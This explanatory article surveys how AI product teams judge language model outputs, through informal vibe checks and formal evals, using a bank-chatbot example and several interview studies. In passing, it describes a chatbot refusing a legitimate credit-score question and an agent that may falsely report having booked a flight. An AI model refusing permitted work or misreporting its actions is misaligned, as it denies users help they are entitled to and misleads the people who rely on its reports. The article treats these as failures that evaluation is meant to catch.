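# Quick checks and formal evaluations: how AI teams judge language model outputs

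## What it means to evaluate a language model's output

Evaluating a language model's output means deciding whether the text is good enough for its purpose. A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text and then continues whatever text it receives, for example by answering a question or summarizing a long document on request. Companies build products such as support chatbots, coding assistants and search tools on these models. They keep changing the products after launch, and after each change they have to find out whether the outputs got better or worse.

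Teams evaluate a language model's outputs in two ways. In a quick check, someone reads a small number of outputs, without fixed criteria, and decides whether the system or a change to it seems good. In a formal evaluation, the team runs the system on a fixed set of inputs, grades the outputs against stated criteria and reports a score, so that it can repeat the same measurement later. Practitioners call a quick check a "vibe check" or a "gut check", and a formal evaluation an "eval".

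### A bank chatbot and one new line

*Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026), a study of how people refine instructions for language models, illustrates most of the vocabulary with an example. A bank's support chatbot should answer finance questions and politely decline the rest. A customer preparing job applications asks how to manage a credit score, and the chatbot declines on the grounds that the question concerns employment. The developer considers this a mistake, since credit scores are central to what the bank helps people with. To correct it, the developer adds a line to the chatbot's instructions telling it to answer questions about credit scores even when the customer brings them up in connection with a job, a home or another life event.

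Those instructions form the system prompt, which the developer writes in advance and the application sends to the model with each customer's message. Husain and Shankar's *AI Evals*, a guide drawn from their teaching of engineers and product managers, recommends putting standing rules and the model's role in the system prompt, and the particular task and its documents in the user's part of the input. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says that even a single sentence giving the model a role affects its behavior and tone.

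The new line therefore applies to every conversation, including those the developer never had in mind. It should get the chatbot to answer the credit-score question, but it might also lead the chatbot to edit job applications, which it used to decline to do. A regression is something that worked before a change and fails after it. Nobody can tell from the wording alone whether the new line causes one, so someone has to run the chatbot and read its outputs.

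### Why the same question gets different answers

Running the chatbot once on a question is not quite enough, because the next answer may differ. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software uses these probabilities to draw one at random. This is called sampling, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives it as the usual reason ChatGPT answers the same question differently.

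A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the likeliest tokens. If the model gives token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, then at temperature $T$ the probability of that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the reply to the credit-score question can begin with only two words. One leads into an answer and has a score of 2, and the other leads into a refusal and has a score of 1. The chatbot begins an answer about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 81% of the time at 0.7. As the temperature approaches zero, it almost never refuses. A developer who tries the question once at a temperature of 1 or 0.7 could easily see a good reply, even though the chatbot refuses one customer in four or five.

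How much a model's outputs vary depends on the temperature setting. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent each prompt to two small models 20 or 30 times. At a temperature of 0.7, nearly every run produced different wording. At zero, the outputs still varied, but less. The number of distinct answers was 24% of the number of runs for one model and 9% for the other.

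The remaining variation comes from how computers do arithmetic. They round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Thinking Machines traces most of the effect to batching, in which a server handles many users' requests together. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order of the additions. A tiny numerical difference can then change which token ranks highest, so the answer a customer gets depends partly on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

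Nicholson's measures cover only wording, and differently worded outputs can mean the same thing. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports a test that comes closer to measuring quality. Because GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature, the researchers had it write test cases for the same 43 software requirements three times. The success rate was close to 96% each time. The number of valid test cases was the same in every run for 33 of the requirements but changed for the other ten. An overall score can therefore stay steady while results on individual items vary, which is a problem for anyone who judges a system from a few items.

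### Why many different answers can be right

Conventional software tests compare an output with the one correct value, which works for a function that converts euros to dollars but not for most of what people ask of a language model. Chrome for Developers' *Introducing AI Evals* gives the example of a tool that writes a motto and picks colors for a company. It suggests that developers who notice that no single motto is correct may conclude that such applications are untestable.

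The bank's chatbot has the same problem in a milder form. One good reply to the credit-score question gives a numbered list of steps, another explains in two sentences what affects a score, and a third asks whether the customer has missed any payments. A test that required an exact match with one of them would reject the other two. Some features of a reply have a definite right answer, though, such as the amount of a fee or whether the chatbot answered when it should have.

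Lee and Kahng note that some applications might prefer to withhold an answer when a question strays toward employment, so the same refusal could be a failure at one bank and correct at another. Researchers call the quality they want to measure a construct, which here is something like "gives customers the help this bank wants to give". The score is a stand-in for the construct, and a team has to write down what it wants before it can build a reasonable stand-in.

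### Ten questions or three hundred

The developer adds the new line and wants to know whether it worked. In a quick check, the developer types ten questions into the chatbot and reads the replies. The questions probably include the credit-score question, a few variations on it, an ordinary question about overdrafts and a request for a poem. The developer keeps the line if the replies look right, without using a list of criteria or recording a score.

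The informal name for this, "vibe check", comes from general slang. Merriam-Webster defines it as a casual or intuitive assessment of the quality of something or someone. The phrase was popular well before chatbots were. In 2019, The Harvard Crimson reported that over a million people had taken an online quiz called "Vibe Check". By the end of 2023, the programmer Simon Willison was calling work with language models "Vibes Based Development" in *Stuff we figured out about AI in 2023*. The term now also covers longer testing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) uses "vibe checks" for hands-on testing in which experienced staff spend significant time with a new model before launch, and *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) includes extended personal use in "vibe-testing".

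For a formal evaluation, the bank's team first needs a test set, which is a collection of inputs, often with correct answers or labels. Suppose it has 300 customer questions, 200 labelled "answer" and 100 labelled "decline". The set needs both kinds because a chatbot that answered everything would score 100% on a set of only finance questions. The team runs the chatbot on all 300 questions with the old system prompt and again with the new one. A grader then decides whether each reply is acceptable. The grader can be program code, a person or another language model, which is called an LLM judge. The judge receives the customer's question, the chatbot's reply and the criterion, and returns pass or fail. The share of replies that pass is the pass rate.

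Suppose the results come out as follows.

| | Passes with new prompt | Fails with new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with old prompt | 255 | 6 |
| Failed with old prompt | 15 | 24 |

The pass rate has risen from 261 out of 300 (87%) to 270 out of 300 (90%). The table also shows that 15 questions improved and 6 got worse, which the two percentages don't reveal. Those 6 may be regressions, but a reply can change between runs even when the prompt stays the same. For this reason, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends several attempts at each task, which it calls trials.

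When a reply fails, the team needs the transcript to find out where things went wrong. The transcript, which Husain and Shankar call a trace, is the full record of one run, including intermediate steps. The bank's chatbot, for example, may have looked up a fee table or used a tool (another program that the model can run) to block a lost card. The final message can be misleading about what happened in these steps. Anthropic gives the example of an agent, a model that acts through tools over many steps, that reports it has booked a flight. The team has to check the airline's database to find out whether the reservation exists.

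An A/B test measures how actual customers react to the change, which neither the ten questions nor the 300 do. The bank gives the old prompt to one randomly chosen group of customers and the new prompt to another, then compares what the groups do or say, such as how often they ask for a human. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, apart from the prompt and chance differences. OpenAI compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers, and patterns of use. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) treats formal evaluations and A/B tests as complements, neither of which replaces the other in products for outside customers.

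### Benchmarks and product evaluations

Most people encounter formal evaluations as benchmarks, which compare many models on shared tasks and are usually public. Husain and Shankar cite GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Terminal-Bench, which tests models on command-line tasks. Developers use benchmark scores to pick a promising model to start from.

A product evaluation measures how well one team's whole system performs that team's own tasks. The system includes the model, the prompt, any retrieval (the step that fetches relevant documents), the tools and the surrounding code. Husain and Shankar give the example of an agent that cancels orders. Its evaluation might check that the agent picked the right order and waited for the cancellation to go through before telling the customer. A high score on graduate science questions is poor evidence that the agent will do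 either. OpenAI makes the same distinction between "frontier evals" of its models and "contextual evals" of a specific product or internal workflow.

Adding the new line to the bank's system prompt does not change the underlying model, so the vendor's published benchmark scores for that model stay the same. Only an evaluation that includes the bank's system prompt can show whether the line changes the replies. The 300-question evaluation includes it, as does the developer's informal check of ten replies.

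### Slow training and fast prompting

Test sets are much older than chatbots. For most of the history of machine learning, changing a system's behavior meant training it again. With language models, this is often done by fine-tuning, which changes the numbers inside the model through further training on examples of the wanted behavior. Lee and Kahng argue that because fine-tuning was slow and costly, preparing data had to be strictly separated from refining the model. A team could assemble and label its test questions separately and use them unchanged on successive versions. When each version took a long time to produce, a slow evaluation at the end added little to the schedule. Keeping the test questions out of training also protected the score, since a model trained on them could do well by memorizing the answers.

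A prompt, by contrast, takes seconds to edit and can be deployed quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, staff changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night to limit the damage, but going back to the earlier model, which they started doing on Monday, took around 24 hours. Neither step involved training.

Because these edits take so little effort, evaluation becomes the slow part. If a person needs one minute to grade a reply, 300 replies take five hours, and a developer who tries 20 wordings in an afternoon has 100 hours of grading to do. Many of these edits are also too small for anyone to guess their effect. Willison described capitalizing some words in a prompt to stress that the output must be valid Markdown, a simple formatting language. He said he had no good way to tell whether the capitals had made a difference.

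An LLM judge can do much of the grading faster, though someone still has to check that its verdicts match the bank's own. A static test set has another weakness that faster grading would not fix. It reflects what the team knew when it wrote the questions. The bank added its new line because a customer asked something nobody had foreseen. If none of the 300 questions combines credit scores with job hunting, the pass rate may not change even if the new line works well.

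## How teams split their evaluation work, and why

Developers usually judge a prompt edit by reading some outputs, and they score outputs much less often. Five practitioners described this routine to Lee and Kahng in hour-long individual interviews, held before the two designed their own testing software. They worked on banking chatbots, call-center summaries, planning assistants and tools that turn plain questions into database queries. Most relied on prompting rather than fine-tuning. Colleagues, testers and early users kept running into unforeseen cases, and each case led to another edit, so the work had no natural end. One practitioner spent two months only adjusting prompts. Accuracy improved, but the team eventually had to settle for what it had.

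Another practitioner's team settled on its system prompt after informal sessions. Three developers spent an hour or two at a time typing in queries and checking the logs. They tried about 100 queries and kept the prompt if the results looked good. Some formal test sets are no bigger, but such a session leaves a team with little to compare the next version against.

Teams turned to formal evaluation when they wanted more confidence or had to justify a change to other people. They labeled every output by hand, which gave them numbers to show clients and company leaders. One practitioner said human review was feasible only about once a month. Most edits in between were based on gut feeling.

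Teams also did more testing when bad outputs could cause more harm. Those with business customers put considerable effort into checking for abusive, biased or brand-damaging outputs. Some customers had their own rules, such as a ban on mentioning competitors' products. Teams that lacked the expertise for these tests sometimes brought in outside vendors.

Five interviews are too few to show how common these habits are. Lee and Kahng also had some reason to look for a gap between the two modes, since they went on to build software to fill it. However, a larger study by other researchers found many of the same habits.

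### What nineteen practitioners do

Between February and May 2025, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on language models. The participants in their study, *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), included engineers, data scientists, designers, researchers and marketing staff, at organizations ranging from fewer than five people to more than 500. They mostly used other companies' models and adapted them through prompts. The study groups what they did into ten practices.

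| Practice | Participants, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| **Running evaluations** | |
| Informal, exploratory "vibe checks" | 12 |
| Collecting feedback from users | 17 |
| Working with experts in the product's field | 15 |
| Automated tests | 13 |
| **Designing evaluations** | |
| Turning vague qualities into criteria | 14 |
| Choosing metrics | 14 |
| Turning one-off methods into reusable ones | 11 |
| **Organizing the work** | |
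| Agreeing with colleagues on what to evaluate | 13 |
| Documenting and sharing methods | 6 |
| Arguing for time and money for evaluation | 10 |

Twelve participants began with vibe checks. One called them irreplaceable, but only three could explain with any clarity what they did during one. Thirteen had also tried automated tests, which means many people used both methods. None had found automated tests as reliable as they wanted, and one described the standard benchmarks as "bordering on useless" for their product. Only three participants used LLM judges.

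Some of the work falls between a quick check and a formal evaluation. A designer building a creative-writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, checked whether each reply sounded like the character, and gave it a mark out of ten in a large spreadsheet. The designer still described the result as based on vibes. A data scientist used quick checks to help decide what a formal evaluation should measure. This person first prompted a model by hand to learn what to look for, then generated many more responses with different models and settings, and finally asked users to rate them.

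### Results that teams cannot act on

Seventeen of the 19 participants had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements. Van der Maden and colleagues call this the results-actionability gap and trace it to two causes.

Feedback can be ambiguous. A team working on a training chatbot gave it to a young Black woman, who found it patronizing. The team had not noticed this and accepted that it needed to respond. But a developer can't tell from the word "patronizing" whether to change the tone, the chatbot's persona, the length of its replies or the order of the conversation.

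The other cause is that a fault can be hard to locate even with a precise score. Suppose the bank's chatbot quotes the wrong overdraft fee. The retrieval step may have fetched last year's fee table, or the model may have misread the correct one. A grader that sees only the final reply marks both as the same failure. One participant described faults that came from a combination of six things, so finding a likely cause meant writing a separate set of tests. Another asked what to do with a score of 4.6 out of ten when nobody knew what had produced it.

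At one company, a participant asked what would happen if the product scored 0.5 for groundedness, which measures how well the documents it retrieved support its answers. The best reply was that the team would monitor the trend. Nobody would say whether a bad score would lead the company to withdraw the product. Another participant had seen teams receive bad results late in development, launch anyway and then live with the known problems.

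Van der Maden and colleagues recommend deciding early how each component is likely to fail, how the team would notice and what the team could adjust. They also advise changing one thing at a time and measuring the effect before the next change. This should find many faults, but not all. For example, if the prompt and the retrieval step each have a fault that is enough to cause the same bad reply, fixing only one appears to achieve nothing. Teams following this advice also need an evaluation they can run after every edit, which is difficult if they rely on a monthly human review.

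The gap affects both modes, since a quick check can produce a vague impression and a formal evaluation can produce an unexplained number. It may be part of why teams go back to reading outputs and transcripts even after they have scores.

### Older studies and newer surveys

Reading outputs by hand was already routine before ChatGPT. For *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* (2022), Zhou, Daumé and colleagues interviewed 18 people who worked on text-generating systems and surveyed 61, many of them academics. In the survey, 77% said they always or often examined generated texts by hand, but only 38% of that group always or often used a formal method to do so. So nearly half of all respondents regularly read outputs without regularly following a formal method.

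In the same survey, 71% of respondents considered inspection by practitioners reliable, compared with 50% for automatic metrics, many of which compared an output's words with those of a reference text. Even so, 85% used automatic metrics always or often. Informal evaluation was especially common for qualities that are hard to count. For example, 43% judged style or tone informally, such as by eye, while 18% measured linguistic style systematically.

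Microsoft developers reported similar problems once they began adding language models to products. Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, interviewed 26 employees and emailed a survey to almost 12,900. Of the 332 responses, 182 covered language models. Among respondents, 76.6% reported that manual testing took too much labor, and 36.3% reported a lack of proper or consistent evaluation. Van der Maden and colleagues cite these figures as the share of effort spent on manual testing and the share of teams with proper evaluation, neither of which the survey measured.

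Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight people for *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*. All eight read outputs by hand, anywhere from two or three to a thousand. One start-up founder printed out a thousand outputs and noted which ones worked, to help choose a model. All eight said that automatic evaluations had not helped them develop applications. Several had checked whether benchmark scores predicted which model would work best for them and found no correlation.

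More recent surveys suggest that automated evaluation is still a minority practice. Vercel's *What is LLM evaluation?* reports a survey from late 2024 and early 2025 in which 70% of 656 respondents tested outputs manually, 34% ran automated evaluations and 15% had no formal evaluation. The shares total more than 100%, so some respondents must have given more than one answer. Vercel sells services for building AI applications, and its article recommends several of them for running evaluations.

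A later survey, from December 2025 and January 2026, found even less automation. *AlphaEval* (2026), a paper on evaluating agents in commercial use, surveyed 50 companies linked to a start-up accelerator and got answers from 27. Nine relied solely on inspecting small samples by hand, and three had structured test sets with automated evaluation. Seven had no explicit criteria. Seventeen reported low confidence, which the paper links to a lack of reliable ways to evaluate. Young companies may have less automation than the developers Vercel reached, so the result does not show that automation declined after Vercel's survey.

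In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied agents that already had real users. Fifteen of the 20 teams they interviewed had no curated set of tasks with expected outputs and relied instead on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. In an accompanying survey, 74% of respondents reported human checking and 52% reported using LLM judges. The 74% also includes people who approve an agent's work while the product is running, such as an engineer who decides whether to carry out its recommendation, so it does not measure how many teams use quick checks.

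Several of these percentages come from very few answers. Only 31 people answered the question about human checking, so a standard 95% interval around the 74% runs from about 57% to 86%. For the three companies out of 27 with automated evaluation, it runs from about 4% to 28%. These ranges assume random samples, but the researchers mostly found participants through professional networks, events or an accelerator. People who agree to an hour-long interview about evaluation probably care about it more than most. Teams that gave up on formal evaluation are probably missing, so the interview studies probably understate how much of the work is informal.

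The studies also rely on what people say they do, which is a particular weakness with vibe checks because most people who relied on them could not describe them well. The samples are good enough to show that both modes exist in many kinds of company, and they are fairly informative about the reasons, but they are a poor basis for estimating what share of all teams works this way.

### Why the work divides

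Speed is the most obvious reason for the split. By reading a few replies, a developer can get some idea of whether an edit helped before making the next one, while a monthly score comes too late. The score also combines the effects of every edit made since the previous score. If the team made 40 edits and the pass rate rose by three points, some edits may have helped and others done damage, but the team can't tell which from the score.

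Labor limits how often teams can run a formal evaluation. Pan and colleagues found teams that spent months collecting and labeling data because no public data existed for their field. Other teams customized the product so heavily for each client that no single test set worked for all clients. A Microsoft employee told Nahar and colleagues that the team had to go through everything again after changing the model or prompt. Experts are expensive. One participant told van der Maden and colleagues that internal testers found the work boring.

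Many products also lack an agreed right answer. Another Microsoft employee said the hardest part was deciding what counts as a bug, which caused many arguments. Van der Maden and colleagues heard about test sessions in which a system did something only roughly related to a user's request. The technical staff thought it was a bug, but the user was delighted and thought the system had done exactly what they wanted. A team has to settle such disagreements before it can label anything, whereas a developer doing a quick check can rely on their own view.

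A program can often check a coding agent's work immediately. In Pan and colleagues' interviews, teams with coding agents could compile the code and run tests, which let them make changes faster. Teams whose agents help with insurance approvals get feedback much later, through financial losses or delays for patients. If teams separate quick checks from formal evaluations partly because they lack correct answers to check against, the separation should be smaller in coding than in insurance, and the interviews are consistent with that.

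Finally, the two kinds of evidence have different audiences. A gut feeling may be enough for the developer who has it, but it is hard to present to a client. One of van der Maden and colleagues' participants chose the F1 score, which combines two kinds of classification accuracy, because it gave colleagues a single number they could follow without knowing exactly what it meant. Another team settled on groundedness because product managers understood it and objected to it least. Similarly, 77% of the researchers Zhou and colleagues surveyed said one purpose of evaluation was to report results in a paper.

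What a team measures can depend on who will use the results. A manager setting a budget may be persuaded by a score and have no use for a detailed list of failures, but the score may be of little use to the developer who has to fix the system. A team may therefore keep doing quick checks even when it has a good score to report.

### Whether teams need formal evaluations

Anthropic describes relying on manual testing as a stage that teams building agents outgrow. It says they get surprisingly far with manual testing, intuition and use of their own product, but this breaks down after the agent goes into production and starts to grow. When users say the agent feels worse after a change, the team can only guess whether they are right. The team also cannot tell a real regression from chance variation or test the change on hundreds of cases before release.

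Vercel is more critical of manual review, arguing that reviewers only try the paths they remember to try. Its article describes teams that changed one word of a system prompt, tested it by hand and learned a week later that they had broken the output format for a whole class of inputs. Limited coverage is a weakness of manual review, but fixed test sets have it too.

Van der Maden and colleagues call informal reading a necessary adaptation to language models, not just a substitute until better metrics arrive, and they give four reasons. Model providers aim for broad abilities while a product needs reliability in one setting, so public benchmarks are of little help. Outputs vary and users legitimately disagree about quality, so teams have to negotiate what success means. Familiar metrics produce numbers that don't show teams what to do next. New evaluation tools take time to learn and may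 not be worth that time. The researchers also note that the earlier studies by Zhou and colleagues and by Nahar and colleagues found the same habits.

That last point is fairly weak evidence, because people would also keep using an easy method if the better one still took a lot of effort. New tools could become easier to learn, and a team can build its own test set when public benchmarks don't fit. Disagreement among users is a more lasting problem, because no tool will make everyone agree on whether a reply is patronizing. But it doesn't affect everything a product does. A bank's customers, for example, are unlikely to disagree about the amount of a fee.

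Disagreement about quality is also a reason to use human judgment, and formal evaluations can use it too. The bank could ask several people to judge the tone of the same 50 replies before and after each change, and record their answers. Van der Maden and colleagues' argument is therefore a stronger case for keeping people involved than for leaving their judgments unrecorded. They seem to accept much of this, since they say only that interpretive methods may be necessary in some contexts, and they want to help teams make those methods more systematic.

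Some builders think most teams can do without formal evaluations. In the post *Evals are a scam. And we're being gaslit into believing they aren't*, a start-up founder argues that most AI products need logging, quality assurance and taste instead, even though the founder's company had raised venture capital to sell evals. The founder's opinion is informed by one-to-one conversations with AI engineers, but those conversations don't test whether products without evals turn out as well.

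Husain and Shankar, who teach a paid course on the subject, answer this kind of objection in *AI Evals*. They regard evaluation as part of development, much like debugging, and report spending 60–80% of development time on evaluation and error analysis, mostly to understand failures rather than to build automated checks. They suggest, at a minimum, that one person who knows the users spend 30 minutes reading 20 to 50 outputs after each significant change. They fix many of the problems they find straight away and build an automated check only if the failure justifies the effort.

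This is closer to the founder's "quality assurance and taste" than the title of the post suggests. Both sides want someone with good judgment to look at what the product does. Husain and Shankar also ask that person to write down, group and count the failures, and they turn the important ones into tests the team can repeat. For a small product with few users, the notes alone may be enough. Repeatable tests become more valuable once several people are changing the prompt, because nobody can remember every case that used to work.

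Even advocates of evals can find them difficult. Willison (2025) called a robust approach to evals the most important difference between reliable AI systems and development that relies on hope. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Willison (2026) admitted that he still didn't have a great feel for how to tell whether a revised system prompt had improved a product.

That conversation was with Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar, who work on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The product began in February 2025, and the team at first made quick changes based on feedback from employees and outside users. According to Anthropic, the team added evals later, first for narrow matters such as concise replies and file edits, then for more complex ones such as over-engineering, where the agent builds more than the task needs. Shihipar recalled that when he introduced a tool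 that lets the agent ask the user a question, the team had fewer evals and relied heavily on employees trying the product.

By July 2026, the team had a suite of external evals and a larger internal one, and ran both on each new model to check that it was better than the last. Wu told Willison that they were still not completely confident that a change to the system prompt was an improvement. They focused first on whether the agent fixed the bugs and passed the tests, which a program can check. They learned about other problems through complaints. Users disliked being told to go to sleep, or having the agent finish two parts of a five-part job and ask whether to continue. The team ranked such problems and built evals for them one by one.

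Claude Code's history fits Anthropic's view that formal evaluation becomes necessary as a product grows. It fits less well with the idea that teams stop using informal evidence, because Anthropic still gives new features to its own employees first and releases them only if enough people use them and keep using them. Claude Code is also a single case, described by the company that makes it, and Anthropic has far more money and expertise than most companies.

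An audience member asked whether Anthropic would build evaluation tools for its customers. Wu said the company had considered it, but that tools were less of a constraint than the skill and the long time needed to build good evals.

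## How a quick check works and what it catches

In a quick check, a developer chooses some inputs, reads the outputs, judges them and decides what to do about the change. The developer's choices at each step affect which problems they find.

### From a few questions to a decision

The bank's developer begins with the credit-score question, because the new line is meant to fix the chatbot's answer to it. The other questions to try depend on the product. Lee and Kahng found that teams building assistants for database queries often sorted their examples into easy, medium and hard ones, partly to make sure that simple questions kept working. Teams with customer-facing products such as banking chatbots worried about irrelevant or nonsensical questions, because real users "try anything", out of curiosity or to find the limits. One of the developer's ten questions is a request for a poem, which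 tests whether the chatbot treats the request as unrelated to banking and declines it helpfully.

Next, the developer reads the replies, often alongside the old version's, because some faults are easier to see in a comparison. Suppose the chatbot used to answer the overdraft question in three sentences, and with the new prompt it starts with a paragraph on how overdrafts affect credit scores. The new reply is accurate and might look fine on its own, but comparing it with the old one suggests that the new line in the prompt is changing answers to unrelated questions. Several people can also read the replies together. One start-up founder told Gero and colleagues that the company put a few people in a conference room with a lot of outputs and had them read every one.

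The developer judges the replies mostly by unwritten criteria. No rule mentioned credit scores in overdraft answers, but the developer can tell that the paragraph about them is in the wrong place. In the same reading, the developer also judges accuracy, length, tone and whether a customer could act on the advice.

Finally, the developer keeps the line, rewrites it, drops it or tries more questions. One bad reply proves that the new prompt can fail in that way, but a developer who sees ten good replies could easily have missed other failures. A quick check can also be useful without a verdict. A data scientist told van der Maden and colleagues about deliberately showing coworkers an imperfect prototype so that they would see its errors and start thinking about safeguards.

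### What testers try and what they look for

In a more detailed study of this kind of testing, Itzhak and colleagues define vibe-testing as evaluation through interaction, in which testers adapt both what they ask and how they judge the answers. A benchmark usually keeps both the same, no matter who will use the model.

The researchers first surveyed 51 volunteers from social media. Nearly all had a technical background, and 92% used AI tools daily. 82% said they had vibe-tested a model. Among those who answered a later question, 86% had come across a model that felt significantly better or worse than its benchmark scores suggested.

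Nearly three-quarters of the testers tried tasks from their own work, and 65% compared outputs from different models. Some gave deliberately vague instructions to see how the model responded (45%) or ran the same prompt more than once (39%). About half made up their prompts as they went along. Only 10% had a consistent set, and only 18% had a "golden prompt", a single test they always use on a new model. Asked what mattered most in a response, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity, 41% fit with their own workflow and 33% tone or style.

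The survey is a poor guide to how common vibe-testing is. Its introduction described it as a study of vibe-testing, which probably attracted people who do it, and its definition included testing people do unconsciously. The 86% is also easy to misread, because respondents could answer yes if just one model had surprised them. Asked how closely personal impressions matched benchmark results in general, half of those who answered chose five or six on a seven-point scale.

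Itzhak and colleagues also collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube reviews, Reddit threads, blogs and news articles. Each named a model, described at least one concrete test and gave a qualitative opinion. Two language models extracted the tests, and the researchers checked and corrected the results. They derived seven dimensions of the input and eleven of the output from the comparisons and the survey.

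| Dimension | What it covers |
|---|---|
| **Inputs** | |
| Task type | Writing, debugging, planning and so on |
| Complexity | Length, number of steps and number of requirements |
| Real-world context | Details from an actual job or situation |
| Persona | Who is asking, or who the answer is for |
| Underspecification | How much the request leaves unsaid |
| Constraints | Rules about format, length or sources |
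| Reference material | Whether the tester supplies a document, code or data |
| **Outputs** | |
| Comparison setup | Side-by-side reading, repeated runs, several variants |
| Correctness | Whether the answer is right and meets the requirements |
| Clarity | How easy the answer is to follow |
| Cognitive load | How much the reader has to take in at once |
| Style and tone | Whether the answer suits the person and the occasion |
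| Workflow fit | Whether the person can use the answer in their work |
| Friction | Whether the model ignores or resists what the person wants |
| Ambiguity handling | Whether the model asks useful questions or makes sensible assumptions |
| Reliability | Consistency across runs and small changes in wording |
| Trustworthiness | Unsafe advice, but also needless refusals |
| Anthropomorphism | Whether the exchange feels natural or robotic |

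The researchers chose the 40 comparisons for variety, so the list can't show how often testers pay attention to each dimension, but it does work as a checklist. The bank developer's ten questions cover several task types, but they are probably all short and tidy. The customer whose question prompted the check mentioned being in the middle of applying for jobs.

### An experiment with four imaginary users

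Itzhak and colleagues automated these adaptations to find out whether they change which model is judged better. They described four imaginary users: a beginner student, an intermediate learner, an AI researcher and an advanced developer. The beginner wants clear, well-explained code, while the advanced developer wants efficient solutions with little guidance. Each description included weights for seven output qualities, such as clarity and workflow fit.

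A language model then rewrote coding problems as each user might put them. One problem is to write a Python function that checks whether two numbers differ at exactly one bit position. In the beginner's version, a student learning Python for introductory statistics asks for an explanation before each block of code and a few small experiments to try afterwards. As a control, the researchers also produced neutral paraphrases, which changed the wording but added nothing about the user.

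The researchers took 100 problems from each of two coding benchmarks, MBPP+ and HumanEval+. They ran all four pairs of models on MBPP+ and two of the pairs on HumanEval+. If only one model's code passed the benchmark's tests, that model won the problem. Otherwise, LLM judges compared the two answers from the imaginary user's point of view, and the user's weights determined the winner. The judges saw each pair of answers in both orders so that neither model gained from coming first.

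The most striking reversal was between GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model. The table gives GPT-5.1's win rate on MBPP+.

| Prompt | Beginner | Intermediate | AI researcher | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| Neutral paraphrase | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.93 |
| Personalized | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

For the beginner, GPT-5.1's win rate rose from 0.03 to 0.77 once the prompt asked for explanations. Rewording alone does not explain the increase, since the neutral paraphrases had almost no effect. When the researchers read some of the answers, they found that GPT-5.1 often went straight to the solution, whereas GPT-OSS-20B wrote long answers like a tutor's. The original prompts didn't mention a beginner, so GPT-OSS-20B had an advantage because it explained things by default.

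The effect varied between pairs of models. For the beginner, GPT-5.1's win rate against the older GPT-4o rose from 0.09 to 0.94, and Gemini 3 Pro's against the much smaller Gemma 3 4B rose from 0.48 to 0.93. The win rate between two sizes of Qwen3 stayed at 0.54.

The result of a quick check depends on the reader's criteria as well as the prompts. In the top row of the table, the prompts are the same for all four users and only the judging differs. GPT-5.1 won 3% of the time for the beginner and 91% for the advanced developer. Two people could therefore read the same outputs carefully and reach opposite conclusions about which model is better.

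The size of the beginner's reversal depends on the method. On HumanEval+, GPT-5.1's win rate went from 0.03 to 0.60. When a different model rewrote the prompts and GPT-5.1 was removed from the judges, the win rate reached 0.40, so GPT-5.1 still lost most of the comparisons. Adding one to three words to the prompt, as in "a simple function", raised it to 0.16. In another check, the researchers counted a problem as a tie whenever both models solved it. The win rate then rose from 0.02 to 0.10, with 86% of the personalized problems tied. Most of the original reversal must therefore come from problems that both models solved, where the judges were comparing presentation. Tests that only run the code would miss differences in presentation, but the result also depends heavily on the judges' taste.

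Six graduate students checked the LLM judges on 32 comparisons, deciding whether one answer was better or the two were tied. On the original prompts, the students agreed with one another about 94% of the time and with the judges about 89% of the time. On the personalized prompts, they agreed with one another only 40% of the time, which is no better than chance. The answers to these prompts were long, and the students admitted to skimming some of them. Only eight of the 32 comparisons used personalized prompts, and Itzhak and colleagues call that part of the check inconclusive and say they cannot rule out a systematic bias in the judges. The students never compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-OSS-20B, so no human judgments support the jump from 0.03 to 0.77.

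The evidence is therefore stronger for the effect of criteria than for the effect of personalized prompts. Even the evidence for criteria looks somewhat stronger than it is, because the researchers had filtered out comparisons on which the LLM judges disagreed too much. Still, it takes the bank's developer very little effort to type questions the way customers write them, with the job applications left in.

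### What reading finds that nobody thought to measure

A formal evaluation applies only the criteria someone has set. If the criterion is whether the chatbot answers credit-score questions, a condescending answer passes, and so does one that puts the useful advice after three paragraphs of warnings. Someone reading the answers can notice either fault without looking for it.

Criteria are especially hard to write for qualities that depend on context. Van der Maden and colleagues report that the team behind Google's NotebookLM found both yes-or-no ratings and rating scales inadequate for judging whether its AI-generated podcasts were entertaining, partly because humor depends so much on the situation. A co-founder of a company that makes writing software told Gero and colleagues that staff relied on "our own literary skills" to judge outputs.

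Reading can also reveal rare, strange replies. The founder who filled a conference room with readers wanted them to catch problematic outliers because these damage users' trust. An average can hide such cases. If the bank's chatbot gives 299 good replies and insults one customer, its pass rate is 99.7%. Small errors can be just as serious. An engineer working on medical speech software told van der Maden and colleagues that one wrong word can negate an entire clinical report. A metric that counts the words an output shares with a reference text would hardly change if the output left out a "not".

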